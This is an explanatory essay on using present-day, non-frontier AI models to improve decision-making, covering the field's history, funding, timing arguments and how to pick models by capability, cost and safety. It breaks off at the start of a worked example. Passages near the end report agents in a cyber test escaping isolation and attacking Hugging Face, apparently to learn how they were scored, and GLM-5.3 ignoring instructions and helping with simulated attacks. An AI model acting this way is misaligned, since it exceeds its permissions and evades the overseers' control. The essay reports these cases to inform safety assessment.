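# Using present-day AI to improve judgement, prioritisation and institutions before more capable systems arrive

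## The proposal and the terms it uses

Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI want to use existing AI systems to improve human decisions. They argue that these systems could help people find out what is true, choose what to work on first and reach agreement, and that this help would matter most if it came before far more powerful systems make mistakes more harmful. Much of this work is called "AI for epistemics" ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge), although its advocates usually promote tools for negotiation and cooperation too.

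In a modest, hypothetical example of the proposal, an education ministry has three weeks to decide whether to pay for one-to-one tutoring in primary schools. Several hundred studies are relevant, but its two analysts have time to read only about forty. The ministry also has an AI model, released two years ago, that newer models have since surpassed. Software gives the model each study and prompts it to extract the number of pupils, the measured effect and the sentence that supports each figure. The analysts check a sample of those sentences against the original studies, correct any errors they find and write a four-page summary, which the minister reads before deciding.

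### Models, scaffolds and agents

The ministry's AI is a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers set these numbers by having the program repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. They then trained it further to follow instructions. It continues the text it is given, one fragment at a time. It cannot draw on a study that was not in its training text unless someone supplies it. It will produce a fluent answer whether or not it has the facts, which is why the analysts want a supporting sentence for every figure.

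A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it searches, steps, checks and tools for a task. The ministry's scaffold gives the model one study at a time and could also check automatically that each quoted sentence appears in the study. Building a scaffold doesn't change the model's parameters, so a small team can do it without the money and computing power needed to train a model.

The same model can power a tool or an agent, depending on what happens to its output. With a tool, a person reads the output and decides whether to act on it. An agent carries out a series of actions with little human direction. Its software turns the model's output into a command, a message or a payment, feeds the result back to the model and repeats. If the ministry let its model transfer money to the tutoring firms with the best results, it would have built an agent. The distinction is not sharp. The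 "deep research" products cited as examples in 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile for people choosing a career, run many searches unattended, as an agent would. But they end by producing a report, and a mistake in a report does harm only if somebody relies on it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, and a non-frontier model is clearly less capable than the strongest models at that date. A frontier model can therefore become a non-frontier one without changing. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far less capable than the strongest models. Regulators and AI companies also use other criteria, such as the computing power used in training.

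### Judgement, prioritisation and institutions

The tutoring case involves problems of judgement, prioritisation and institutions. Judgement means working out whether something is true or how likely it is, such as whether tutoring raises test scores and whether it would do so in this country's schools. Prioritisation means deciding whether tutoring should come ahead of school meals or teacher training, which requires the same facts plus a view of what is worth having. The institutional problem is how the ministry, parliament and parents can reach a decision they will all accept.

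AI's help is easier to check on some of these problems than on others. A forecast can be compared with what happened. A ranking of research projects is much harder to score, since nobody sees what the rejected projects would have produced. A public decision can be based on excellent evidence and still fail because the losing side never accepted the procedure.

80,000 Hours use a simpler division. Epistemic tools help people find out what is true or likely. Examples include fact-checkers, forecasting systems and, more speculatively, aids to ethical reasoning. Coordination tools help people with different interests reach or keep an agreement. One might simulate thousands of hours of negotiation before proposing a deal, and another might monitor whether the parties comply. This division has no separate category for prioritisation, though the first serious users may want the tools for that purpose.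 The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps start new projects, hopes to use such tools to set its own strategy and priorities. FLF expect that good ones could redirect millions of dollars a year.

### How the idea developed

Ought, a non-profit research laboratory, built Elicit before most of the theory of AI for epistemics was written. Elicit is an assistant that uses language models to find papers and extract their findings. Later writers on the subject repeatedly cited it as an example.

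*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gave the idea a place within AI safety research. It divided that research into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", with poor epistemics among the risks in the last. The paper drew on the study of industrial accidents, which rarely have a single root cause. Safety culture, commercial pressure, and the awareness and prudence of the people in charge (which the paper calls leadership epistemics) all affect whether an organisation runs a dangerous technology safely. On this view, improving the judgement of an AI company's leaders reduces risk without fixing any fault in a model.

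In January 2024, the researcher Lukas Finnveden published a much fuller agenda, Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024). Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Finnveden gave three reasons for hope. Developers might be able to make AI systems more dependably honest than people typically are. Cheap AI labour would make thorough investigations affordable on many more topics. Experimenters can also control what a model has seen, which they cannot do with a person. For example, they can take a model whose training text stops at a known date, ask it about later events and score its answers. Finnveden also warned of the danger that AI will out-persuade humans, and that people will have their AI assistants permanently shield them from views they dislike.

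Much of the list concerns differential technology development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Finnveden prefers projects that get more use out of models' existing abilities to projects that make models more capable. His reason is that an AI system with goals hostile to people could use its raw ability against them, whereas better methods of drawing out that ability also show people what the system can do.

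He wanted work to start early partly because trust builds slowly, and an institution needs a track record from before a crisis if people are to believe it during one. He also argued that opponents in many controversies might agree now to give AI-based methods weight, because nobody yet knows which side the methods will favour, but would refuse once the answers were out. This is one reason he suggested a non-partisan government agency for AI advice, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office, which has supplied the US Congress with its own budget analysis since the 1970s. The argument is conjecture, and a party that accepted a method in advance could still disown it after an unwelcome answer. He also suggested an organisation that would not depend on such an agreement. It would use AI to study many subjects the way GiveWell studies charities, and publish its research in enough detail for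 outsiders to spot-check it.

That May, Todd (2024), in *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, proposed a company based on the idea. It would build scaffolds around leading models and start with ordinary customers, in finance for example, to gain scale and credibility. It would also give political leaders a free version, so that they would already be using the tool when they had to make a large decision about AI regulation at short notice. Todd thought it would be awkward to choose whether to work closely with an AI company, because doing so would give the startup access to that company's models and decision-makers but make it less independent and therefore less trusted. He admitted that he had no worked-out plan, and his only evidence that the technology was nearly ready was a paper in which a specially trained GPT-4 had forecast fairly well.

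Finnveden returned to the subject in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, August 2024), to ask which technical projects would still matter a few years later. He looked for problems that more computing power will not solve by itself and that AI companies have little reason to spend heavily on. Automatically generating large numbers of forecasting questions and their answers met this standard, but making AI a better general-purpose agent did not. He thought it equally important to get people to trust AI findings neither too much nor too little. He also said that his estimate of the risk of an AI takeover, a personal judgement with no data behind it, would fall by more than half if people had well-calibrated beliefs about that risk (that is, if their probabilities matched how often such things happen).

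Both Finnveden and Todd credit the researcher Carl Shulman, who gave his views on knowledge production and collective decisions in a long interview with 80,000 Hours. The 80,000 Hours profile also draws heavily on a Forethought article. The documents agree partly because their authors read and advise one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among several independent groups would be.

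Finnveden's proposed organisations would use "frontier AI", and Todd wanted products that the next generation of models would improve and not make obsolete. A preference for non-frontier systems is narrower than what either proposed and needs its own reasons, such as price, control or safety. Price is the most obvious, because the cost of each call to a model can decide whether anyone does large-scale work at all. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, an event for building such tools quickly, rested on the claim that models had just become good and cheap enough to review every scientific paper, or to check every sentence of a document. It is less clear whether the cheaper models are reliable enough. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether open models were up to the task yet, the reply was that "we'll partly find out as we go". Such models are more exactly called open-weight,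 meaning that their trained parameters are public and anyone with the hardware can run them.

In 2025 FLF ran a twelve-week programme to train people to work on the proposal, the *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, from 14 July to 3 October. It offered each fellow a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 and office space in the San Francisco Bay Area. FLF described it as a cross between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. Fellows were to draw up roadmaps, build prototypes and present them to possible funders at the end.

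Early in 2026, Forethought published *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, which describes nineteen tools, grouped into five clusters, that builders could develop.

| Cluster | Purpose | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Collective epistemics | Show which claims and sources deserve trust | Reader-approved context on any content; flags on misleading rhetoric; track records of public figures; tests of AI systems for bias and manipulation; tracing of claims to their origin |
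| "Angels-on-the-shoulder" | Help one person decide well at the moment of choice | Feeds that serve long-term wishes; personalised learning; automatic briefings; coaching through questions; warnings before a regrettable act |
| Strategic awareness | Show what is going on and what may follow | Forecasts on request; scenario planning; automated analysis of publicly available intelligence |
| Coordination | Help groups settle differences and find partners | Fast facilitation; automated negotiation; introductions between people who should know each other |
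| Assurance and privacy | Let parties prove things without revealing secrets | Cheap arbitration; confidential monitoring of agreements; controlled disclosure by institutions to the public |

The sketches extend the proposal well beyond the ministry's summary. An automatic briefing is close to what existing products do. In automated negotiation, software bargains for each party, so it is close to being an agent. Confidential monitoring would require rivals to trust a machine with their secrets. Forethought offer the designs as early ideas and expect that the versions worth building could look quite different.

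### Size and funding

80,000 Hours know of only a handful of projects building such tools, while billions of dollars go into more general AI agents. They would like perhaps a few hundred more people to join the field, but recommend the work less widely than their top priorities because so much about it is uncertain. Forethought's researchers are more optimistic about how many people could usefully work in it.

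Funding has been less steady than interest. The largest sum on offer came from the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which planned in its *Request for Proposals* to give $8–10 million for AI forecasting and for "sound reasoning", which includes fact-checkers, argument analysers and tests of whether models are truthful and consistent. A typical grant would have been between $100,000 and $1 million. The call closed on 7 February 2026. On 25 February the foundation announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of the proposals than it had planned, so the $8–10 million shows only what it intended to spend. The fund became inactive on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving continues to make key forecasting grants through other programmes, including one for AI. Courses, fellowships and events may still be able to get funding through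 a standing call from the foundation. On 19 March a university notice, CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), listed "AI for epistemics" among that call's subjects.

Other funders support parts of this work. EA Funds name forecasting as a supporting field for their new Transformative AI Fund, which replaces an older fund for long-term risks. Foresight Institute invites proposals for open-source research assistants and automated forecasting systems (*Request for Proposals*). Cosmos Institute gave 24 builders between $1,000 and $10,000 each in its second round of grants (*AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*).

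In 2026 FLF set aside about $200,000 in prizes for ways of using AI to build trustworthy bodies of evidence, with three test cases: the origin of COVID-19, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are good for people. The first illustrates the difficulty, since six separate statistical analyses of the same evidence had reached results 23 orders of magnitude apart. On 1 October 2026 FLF announced awards of more than $200,000 and said they were "still investing in this space". Several projects from the 2025 fellowship also continue, some with FLF's support, according to the same exchange under Forethought's newsletter, but it was still uncertain then whether there would be more fellowships.

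## Deciding whether to act before more capable systems arrive

One reason to wait before building these tools is that next year's models will probably be cheaper and more capable, and a single instruction to one of them may replace months of engineering on today's. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), the Forethought article behind much of the 80,000 Hours profile, gives the fullest argument against waiting. "Existential security" means safety from disasters that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The argument has four premises: decisions will become harder and need to be made faster, some AI tools would help people make them, the market will supply those tools late, and a small speed-up could change which capability comes first.

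### The timing argument

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) defend the first premise at length. They think AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would take 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

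If the pace of change increased tenfold, it would be hard to manage because people could not think ten times faster and many institutions would keep to fixed timetables. In 2020, for example, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give 15 days' public notice. This does not show that change will be that fast. If it is slower, the market will have longer to supply the tools, and there is less reason to hurry.

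Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt support the second premise with examples of how tools might help. Rival governments might come to share expectations if they both trusted a forecasting system with a good record. AI inspectors might check treaty compliance without leaking the secrets they see. The article also covers tools for particular dangers, such as software that automates AI safety research or detects a new pathogen early. These uses are plausible, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't measure the benefit of any of them, and they warn that some coordination tools could help a small clique take power. The premise therefore has to be established separately for each tool.

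On the third premise, the authors concede that they expect companies to build valuable applications fairly soon after they become possible, and that they find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important one forward by decades. They think the possible gain may be only weeks or months for fashionable or obviously profitable products, but many months or even years for products that are harder to envision or that few customers will pay for. These are guesses, but similar lags have happened before. 80,000 Hours point out that researchers had proved the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020. The example is imperfect, because nobody could have designed a vaccine against that virus before it appeared.

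The fourth premise is that a few months could matter. When AI is improving quickly, a tool six months behind may be much weaker than one built on the latest models. A short speed-up might also mean that a protective tool, such as a way to verify an agreement on AI development, arrives before, rather than after, the systems the agreement is meant to restrain. Arriving first is not always enough, since people may need time to build other systems on top of the protective tool.

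### Speeding up some technologies and slowing down others

Changing the order in this way is called differential technology development. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) distinguishes AI applications, such as a fact-checker, from paradigms, which are basic ways of building AI. People could speed up helpful applications and paradigms or slow down risky ones. For example, a language model working inside a scaffold may be a safer paradigm than an agent trained as a single unit, because people can read more of its intermediate steps.

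Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concentrate on speeding up applications, mainly because this needs nobody's permission. Slowing a technology down usually takes wide agreement, because if one company gives up a profitable but dangerous product, another may build it. A small team can start work on a negotiation tool, and few people will object. But people whose tools would do harm can also start without permission. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also accept in their appendices that some helpful applications could bring dangerous AI closer, and they treat this as a drawback to weigh against the benefits.

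### A worked example

Suppose a government will make all 24 of its major decisions about AI between 12 and 20 months from now, at three a month. Each has a 10% chance of containing an avoidable error. A tool cuts that chance by a fifth, to 8%, so using it prevents an average of 0.02 errors per decision.

If the government waits for the market, the tool arrives at month 18 and covers the last 6 decisions. If a special project delivers it at month 14, it covers the last 18 decisions. Covering 12 more decisions avoids 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 expected errors, or about one error for every four governments in this position. With no tool, the expected number of errors per government would be 2.4.

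This assumes that officials use the tool on the day it arrives. The table shows what happens when they don't, and when the market moves faster.

| Case | Earlier tool in use from | Later tool in use from | Extra decisions covered | Expected errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate adoption | Month 14 | Month 18 | 12 | 0.24 |
| Both tools take six months to adopt | Month 20 | Month 24 | 0 | 0 |
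| Earlier tool takes three months, later tool six | Month 17 | Month 24 | 9 | 0.18 |
| Immediate adoption, but the market delivers at month 15 | Month 14 | Month 15 | 3 | 0.06 |

With a six-month delay, the earlier tool comes into use just as the decisions end, so the project gains nothing. Halving the delay for that tool recovers three-quarters of the original benefit without improving the software. A team that spent its whole budget on finishing early could therefore do worse than one that had future users test a rough version from the start.

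The result also depends on when the decisions are made. If they came between months 20 and 28 and adoption were immediate, both tools would be ready and the speed-up would be worthless. Nobody knows these dates in advance, so a real estimate would have to average over many possible timetables, then subtract the project's cost and any new errors the tool introduced. If an avoidable error cost £50 million on average, the 0.24 in the first row would be worth £12 million before those deductions.

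### Four ways to bring a tool forward

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four levers for speeding up an application.

**Data and evaluation.** Developers can improve a model at a task more easily if they have good examples to train it on and a reliable way to score its attempts. For example, they could collect records of past mistakes to train AI to catch bad decisions, or save the working notes and conversations that researchers normally throw away and use them to automate a kind of research. Scores can be even more useful than examples. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, improved by playing against itself because every game had a clear winner, whereas nobody has an equally clear test of whether an AI system has negotiated well. A good test could also give developers a target to compete on. The authors prefer tests on which progress carries over little to other skills, since otherwise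 the work might improve dangerous abilities too.

**Scaffolds.** A better scaffold can raise a model's performance, and the article groups this with other improvements made after the main training, such as further training on a narrow task. In a recorded discussion of the article, Vaintrob recalled a 2023 paper on such improvements from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress. As she remembered it, they could fairly easily be equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in the computing power used for the main training.

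As AI systems do more of the research, progress on an application will depend more and more on how much computing power it gets. Anyone trying to secure that computing power would need to persuade company leaders, governments and large funders, preferably before they settle their plans. A small team building one tool will usually have little influence over these decisions.

**Barriers outside AI.** A tool that works well may still go unused because it is awkward to operate, nobody trusts its maker, or it would send confidential files to an outside company. Better interfaces, a good reputation and privacy protections can help. In the worked example, addressing these barriers raises the gain from zero to 0.18.

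The paper leaves out learning algorithms and, in most cases, basic model designs, because improvements there are usually too general to favour one application over another.

The most useful kind of intervention changes over time. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a later Forethought article, says that model quality had been the main obstacle two years earlier. By the time of writing, many useful tools could probably run on existing models but lacked development effort. The article predicts that this shortage will ease as AI systems take over more of the engineering. The obstacles would then be computing power, users' trust and the difficulty of telling whether an answer is right when there is no agreed way to check it.

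### What can be left to later AI

A sceptic could accept all this and still prefer to wait. On this view, the outcome depends on whether the most powerful future systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people intend. Misaligned systems would take control regardless of today's decision tools, while people could ask aligned systems to solve everything else.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, extra money for searching by hand today will help only until then. They would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later. But they give three conditions under which waiting is a mistake.

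A problem may arrive before AI can solve it. For instance, a moderately capable system could help a small group seize control of a country, and that group would then control any wiser system that came later.

Opportunities to act may also close. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and officials and chief executives often stay in post for years, so the people in charge at the critical time may already have been chosen. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one country had won, it would have no reason to share. Finnveden similarly argues for agreeing on AI-based methods before anyone knows which side they will favour.

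Early work can change when AI help becomes available, how good it is and who can use it. Collecting specialised data may give AI systems a useful skill a few months sooner. Work on how models should behave could affect whether a later AI adviser challenges a politician's mistaken belief or flatters the politician by agreeing. Rules about data or purchasing may prevent political leaders from using a good system, and work to change those rules can begin before the system exists.

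Finnveden's August 2024 article for Forethought gives a technical example of an opportunity with a deadline. Training a model on documents in date order would let researchers pause at any year and test its forecasts of later events. The developer must choose this order before an expensive training run begins, and a better model released afterwards can't change how the earlier one was trained. Developers are unlikely to choose it unless smaller trials have shown that it doesn't damage the model.

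MacAskill and Moorhouse's test is better for ruling out projects than for ranking the rest. Supporters of almost any project can claim that an opportunity is about to close, so a planner still needs to ask how likely that is and how much difference the project would make.

### Will companies build the tools anyway?

Businesses would pay for better forecasts, and negotiating software could help with mergers as well as treaties. A donor who funds such a product may therefore replace a commercial investor, who then puts the money into something else. Even if the donor's money speeds up development at first, companies may respond by investing less in the product until it is no further along than it would have been without the donor.

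Forethought reply that this correction could take a year or two, which may be long enough to cover an important period. An early product can also attract investors by showing that the idea works, in which case the donor has increased commercial effort. And donors can fund tools that the market neglects. 80,000 Hours expect traders to pay for financial forecasts but see much less commercial demand for forecasts on other subjects or for help with ethical reasoning.

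Choosing neglected tools is the most convincing of these replies, but a tool without paying customers needs donations for as long as it operates. Large donors' plans can change quickly, as when Coefficient Giving decided to close its Forecasting Fund. The tool's likely users may also have little money or freedom to buy software. The best candidates are probably tools that a particular institution has already said it wants to use, but that no single customer will pay for because their benefits are spread across many people.

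### Will the next model make the work obsolete?

AI researchers call the worry behind this objection the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use more computing power tend to overtake systems built on human expertise. For example, neural networks that learned from large amounts of text overtook earlier generations of translation software.

In forecasting tournaments run by Metaculus, a prediction platform, scaffolds and prompts helped bots, but the choice of model mattered more. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that a bot using a single prompt and OpenAI's o1 model came first among the bots in the first quarter of 2025. It ran on the template code that Metaculus gave to every competitor, most of whom had chosen cheaper models. Another bot finished 4th, 17th and 44th in three successive quarters as the competition improved.

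Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that scaffolding had come to make a much larger difference by autumn 2025, when nearly everyone had a strong model. Of the 39 bot-makers who answered, 34 were using frontier models. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven Metaculus analyses, found that the five best bots with scaffolds beat a plain version by 5 to 11 points per question, on a scale that compares forecasters with one another. Plain frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. The review concludes that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in models, although the same figures allow anything from about six to twelve months. Luck probably accounts for some of the lead, since these were the five best bots in the tournament.

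A scaffold could still lose its value as models improve. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested this by running five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three different scaffolds. GAIA is a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model tested, had the largest gap between its scores in its best and worst scaffolds, at 28 percentage points. On the easier questions its gap was only 3 points.

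Those figures exclude runs that failed because of a software fault. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap on the harder questions to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of its lower scores. GPT-5.5 showed a gap of only 6 points. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that strong models no longer need good scaffolds. Scaffolding plausibly stops mattering for tasks a model can do easily but continues to matter for harder ones. Starace did not test whether a scaffold built for last year's model still helps this year's, so a team may have to rebuild its scaffold with each new release.

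In reply to the objection, Vaintrob argues that a tool may be worth building even if the next major model replaces it completely, if it is clearly better than anything else until then and important decisions fall in that interval. In the worked example, if the tool that arrives at month 18 is simply a new general-purpose model, the project's whole value comes from the four months before it. She also hopes for compounding effects, in which an early forecasting tool produces data that helps people build a better one.

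Some work should remain useful when new models arrive. Forethought favour high-quality datasets over scaffolds tailored to one model, because developers can use the same data to train or test later models. Tests also remain useful until every model gets nearly full marks. Finnveden adds that the people who did the work keep their skills, and may be able to improve the next model faster. He doubts that a fixed sequence of programmed steps will remain useful, since he expects future forecasting systems to move freely between different kinds of reasoning.

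Work that has to proceed at human speed is another good candidate for early action. Forethought's examples are collecting people's judgements about what a wise decision looks like and recording a research group's discussions as they happen. More AI labour may not make either much faster. Users' familiarity with a tool and trust in it can also last after its original model is replaced. But they can also last after the tool stops performing well, and a mediocre tool that becomes popular early may be hard to replace, especially if it recommends itself over its rivals. Forethought propose opening tools to outside inspection so that users can check whether a tool still deserves their trust.

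If the education ministry that used an older model to summarise research on tutoring changed models next year, it would probably discard the instructions it had tailored to the old model. But it could keep the sample of studies its analysts had checked, and their corrections, to test whether the new model made fewer mistakes.

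## Choosing a system that is safe enough and capable enough

The education ministry's model is non-frontier because newer models have overtaken it. The ministry still has to check separately whether the model is safe and whether it is good enough to summarise research on tutoring, because being non-frontier guarantees neither.

### Three meanings of "non-frontier"

People use "non-frontier" to mean that a model is behind the current best, that it falls below some fixed level of capability, or that testers have judged it safe. A model can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

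A model can fall behind the best without becoming any safer, as OpenAI's GPT-5 did. It scored 150 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. That put it ahead of every other model when it came out in August 2025. GPT-5.5, released the following April, scored 158. GPT-5 itself had not changed, so it stayed on the same side of any fixed threshold.

A model can also trail the best models and still be capable enough to cause concern. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 trails the leading closed models but matches Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on short hacking tasks. Anyone who thought Opus 4.6 too dangerous to release without safeguards would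 have to say the same of GLM-5.2.

Models that trail the frontier can still do badly on safety tests. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, well behind the leading US models on such tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards still failed to stop it from helping with attacks.

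Those results matter most to someone deciding whether to let the public download a model. As AISI point out, the developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards. A ministry that wants summaries has more reason to care whether its model invents figures or ignores instructions than whether it would help a hacker.

Thresholds can also mark the point at which a model becomes useful. The analyst firm RedMonk argues that buyers should ask whether a model is good enough, and suggests the level of the leading closed models of November 2025 as one threshold. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports RedMonk's view that open-weight models reached that level between April and July 2026.

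### How far behind are open-weight models?

An organisation that wants to run a model on its own machines will normally need an open-weight one. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, but warned against applying this result to other skills.

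Newer estimates of the lag differ. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a broader index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released on 4 November, because the gap grows every day until another open model improves on it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

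The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also urges caution about the private results, because testers often use outside companies to run the open models, and those companies may do so badly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to advanced chips and to the outputs of American models, though new releases could soon overturn that forecast.

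For a small organisation, size may matter more than any of these lags. RedMonk considers Kimi K3 too large to run locally in practice. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, with 65 points in late November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, and two smaller models of a kind people can often run locally, Qwen 3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini, had 20 each. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched earlier frontier performance within a year. So an organisation with modest hardware will probably be about a year behind the frontier, and perhaps more. Whether that is too far behind depends on the job. Sorting letters by subject, for example, is much easier than most of what these indexes test.

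### What a fixed capability costs

Sellers usually quote a price per token, a token being the fragment of text that a model reads or writes in one step. Buyers need the price of a finished piece of work:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

A model with cheap tokens can therefore be expensive if it writes a great deal before answering or often fails.

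The price of matching an earlier model has fallen quickly. In January 2025, Epoch AI described DeepSeek-R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. AISI's tests allow a more careful comparison because AISI reports the cost of both a fixed number of tokens and a solved task. Each row below compares a closed model with an open-weight model that came out four or five months later and did about equally well on short hacking tasks.

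| Models compared | 100 million tokens in a long simulated attack | One task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 (1.8 times cheaper) | $15.17 and $6.12 (2.5 times cheaper) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 (71 times cheaper) | $12.50 and $0.28 (45 times cheaper) |

The price per token understates the saving from GLM-5.2. It overstates the saving from DeepSeek V4-Pro, probably because that model used more tokens on each task. Even the price per task makes V4-Pro look like better value than it is if the buyer's work is long and complicated. In the simulated attack, V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that had not been at the frontier, so $1.19 spent on V4-Pro did not buy the same performance as $85 spent on Opus. AISI calculated these costs from advertised prices, and actual bills may differ.

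Open-weight models are not always cheaper. In a test by the company A Security, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed software flaw, but GLM-5.3, also open-weight, cost $10.49, more than the cheapest closed model at $9.54. These figures exclude several parts of a full scan and come from a single company's scaffold.

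### What the system is allowed to do

The harm a system can do depends on its permissions as well as its capability. A model that only reads supplied documents and returns text may mislead its users, but it can't send the documents anywhere. An agent with internet access, even a much less capable one, could send a confidential file to the wrong address or follow an instruction that a stranger had hidden in a web page.

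Capability still matters, because a strong agent may get past its restrictions. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Closed frontier models refused to help Hugging Face with its defence because of their safeguards. The company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

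The agents had hacking skills, tools and a task that called for both, so the incident is poor evidence that a document summariser would attack anyone, but better evidence that operators can be wrong about whether a system is isolated.

Written instructions are an even weaker barrier. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce computer code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported flaws outside its assigned target in at least 4.5% of cases, compared with under 2.5% for the other models. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model obeys restrictions before giving it wider access. A public body can protect itself by removing the network connection, granting access only to the files needed for the task and keeping a log, whether or not AI companies pause frontier development.

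### Tests of honesty, calibration and slant

A model is accurate if what it tells users is true, and honest if what it tells them matches what it otherwise treats as true. To test honesty, researchers can ask a model a neutral question, then repeat the question after giving it a reason to lie, such as an instruction to promote a product. If the answer changes, the model was probably dishonest in one of the two cases. A model that is consistently wrong can still pass this test. Researchers can test for sycophancy in a similar way, by having the user state a mistaken opinion first and checking whether the model agrees. Sycophancy can also weaken the user's own judgement.

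Testers measure calibration by grouping a model's answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. If a model assigns 90% confidence to 1,000 answers and 750 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Even perfectly calibrated scores may not help users choose which answers to check. If a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer and 80% are right, its calibration is perfect, but the scores don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

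To check for political slant, testers often ask a model for the best case for a policy and the best case against it, then compare the quality of the answers and how often the model refuses. Chinese models are a particular worry because their developers must follow Beijing's content rules. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which argues for more American open-weight releases, adds that independent tests have found these models much easier to hijack than American ones. This matters when a model reads text written by the public, which may include instructions intended to manipulate it.

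A model can do well on mirror-image questions and still treat two sides differently when it summarises them. Suppose 10,000 supporters of a proposal and 10,000 opponents all raise concerns about its cost. If the model catches 95% of the supporters' comments but only 80% of the opponents', the summary will count 9,500 supporters and 8,000 opponents, so supporters will appear to be 54% of the people worried about cost. Someone who checked only the overall accuracy, 87.5%, would miss this difference.

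A model may also have already seen the answers to a public test. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in publicly available code, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. An organisation can avoid most of this problem by testing models on its own unpublished cases.

### A worked choice: 50,000 confidential responses

A health authority that asks the public about closing some local clinics might receive 50,000 written responses, many of which describe the writer's illnesses. It could run an older open-weight model on its own server or pay to use a frontier model on a supplier's computers.

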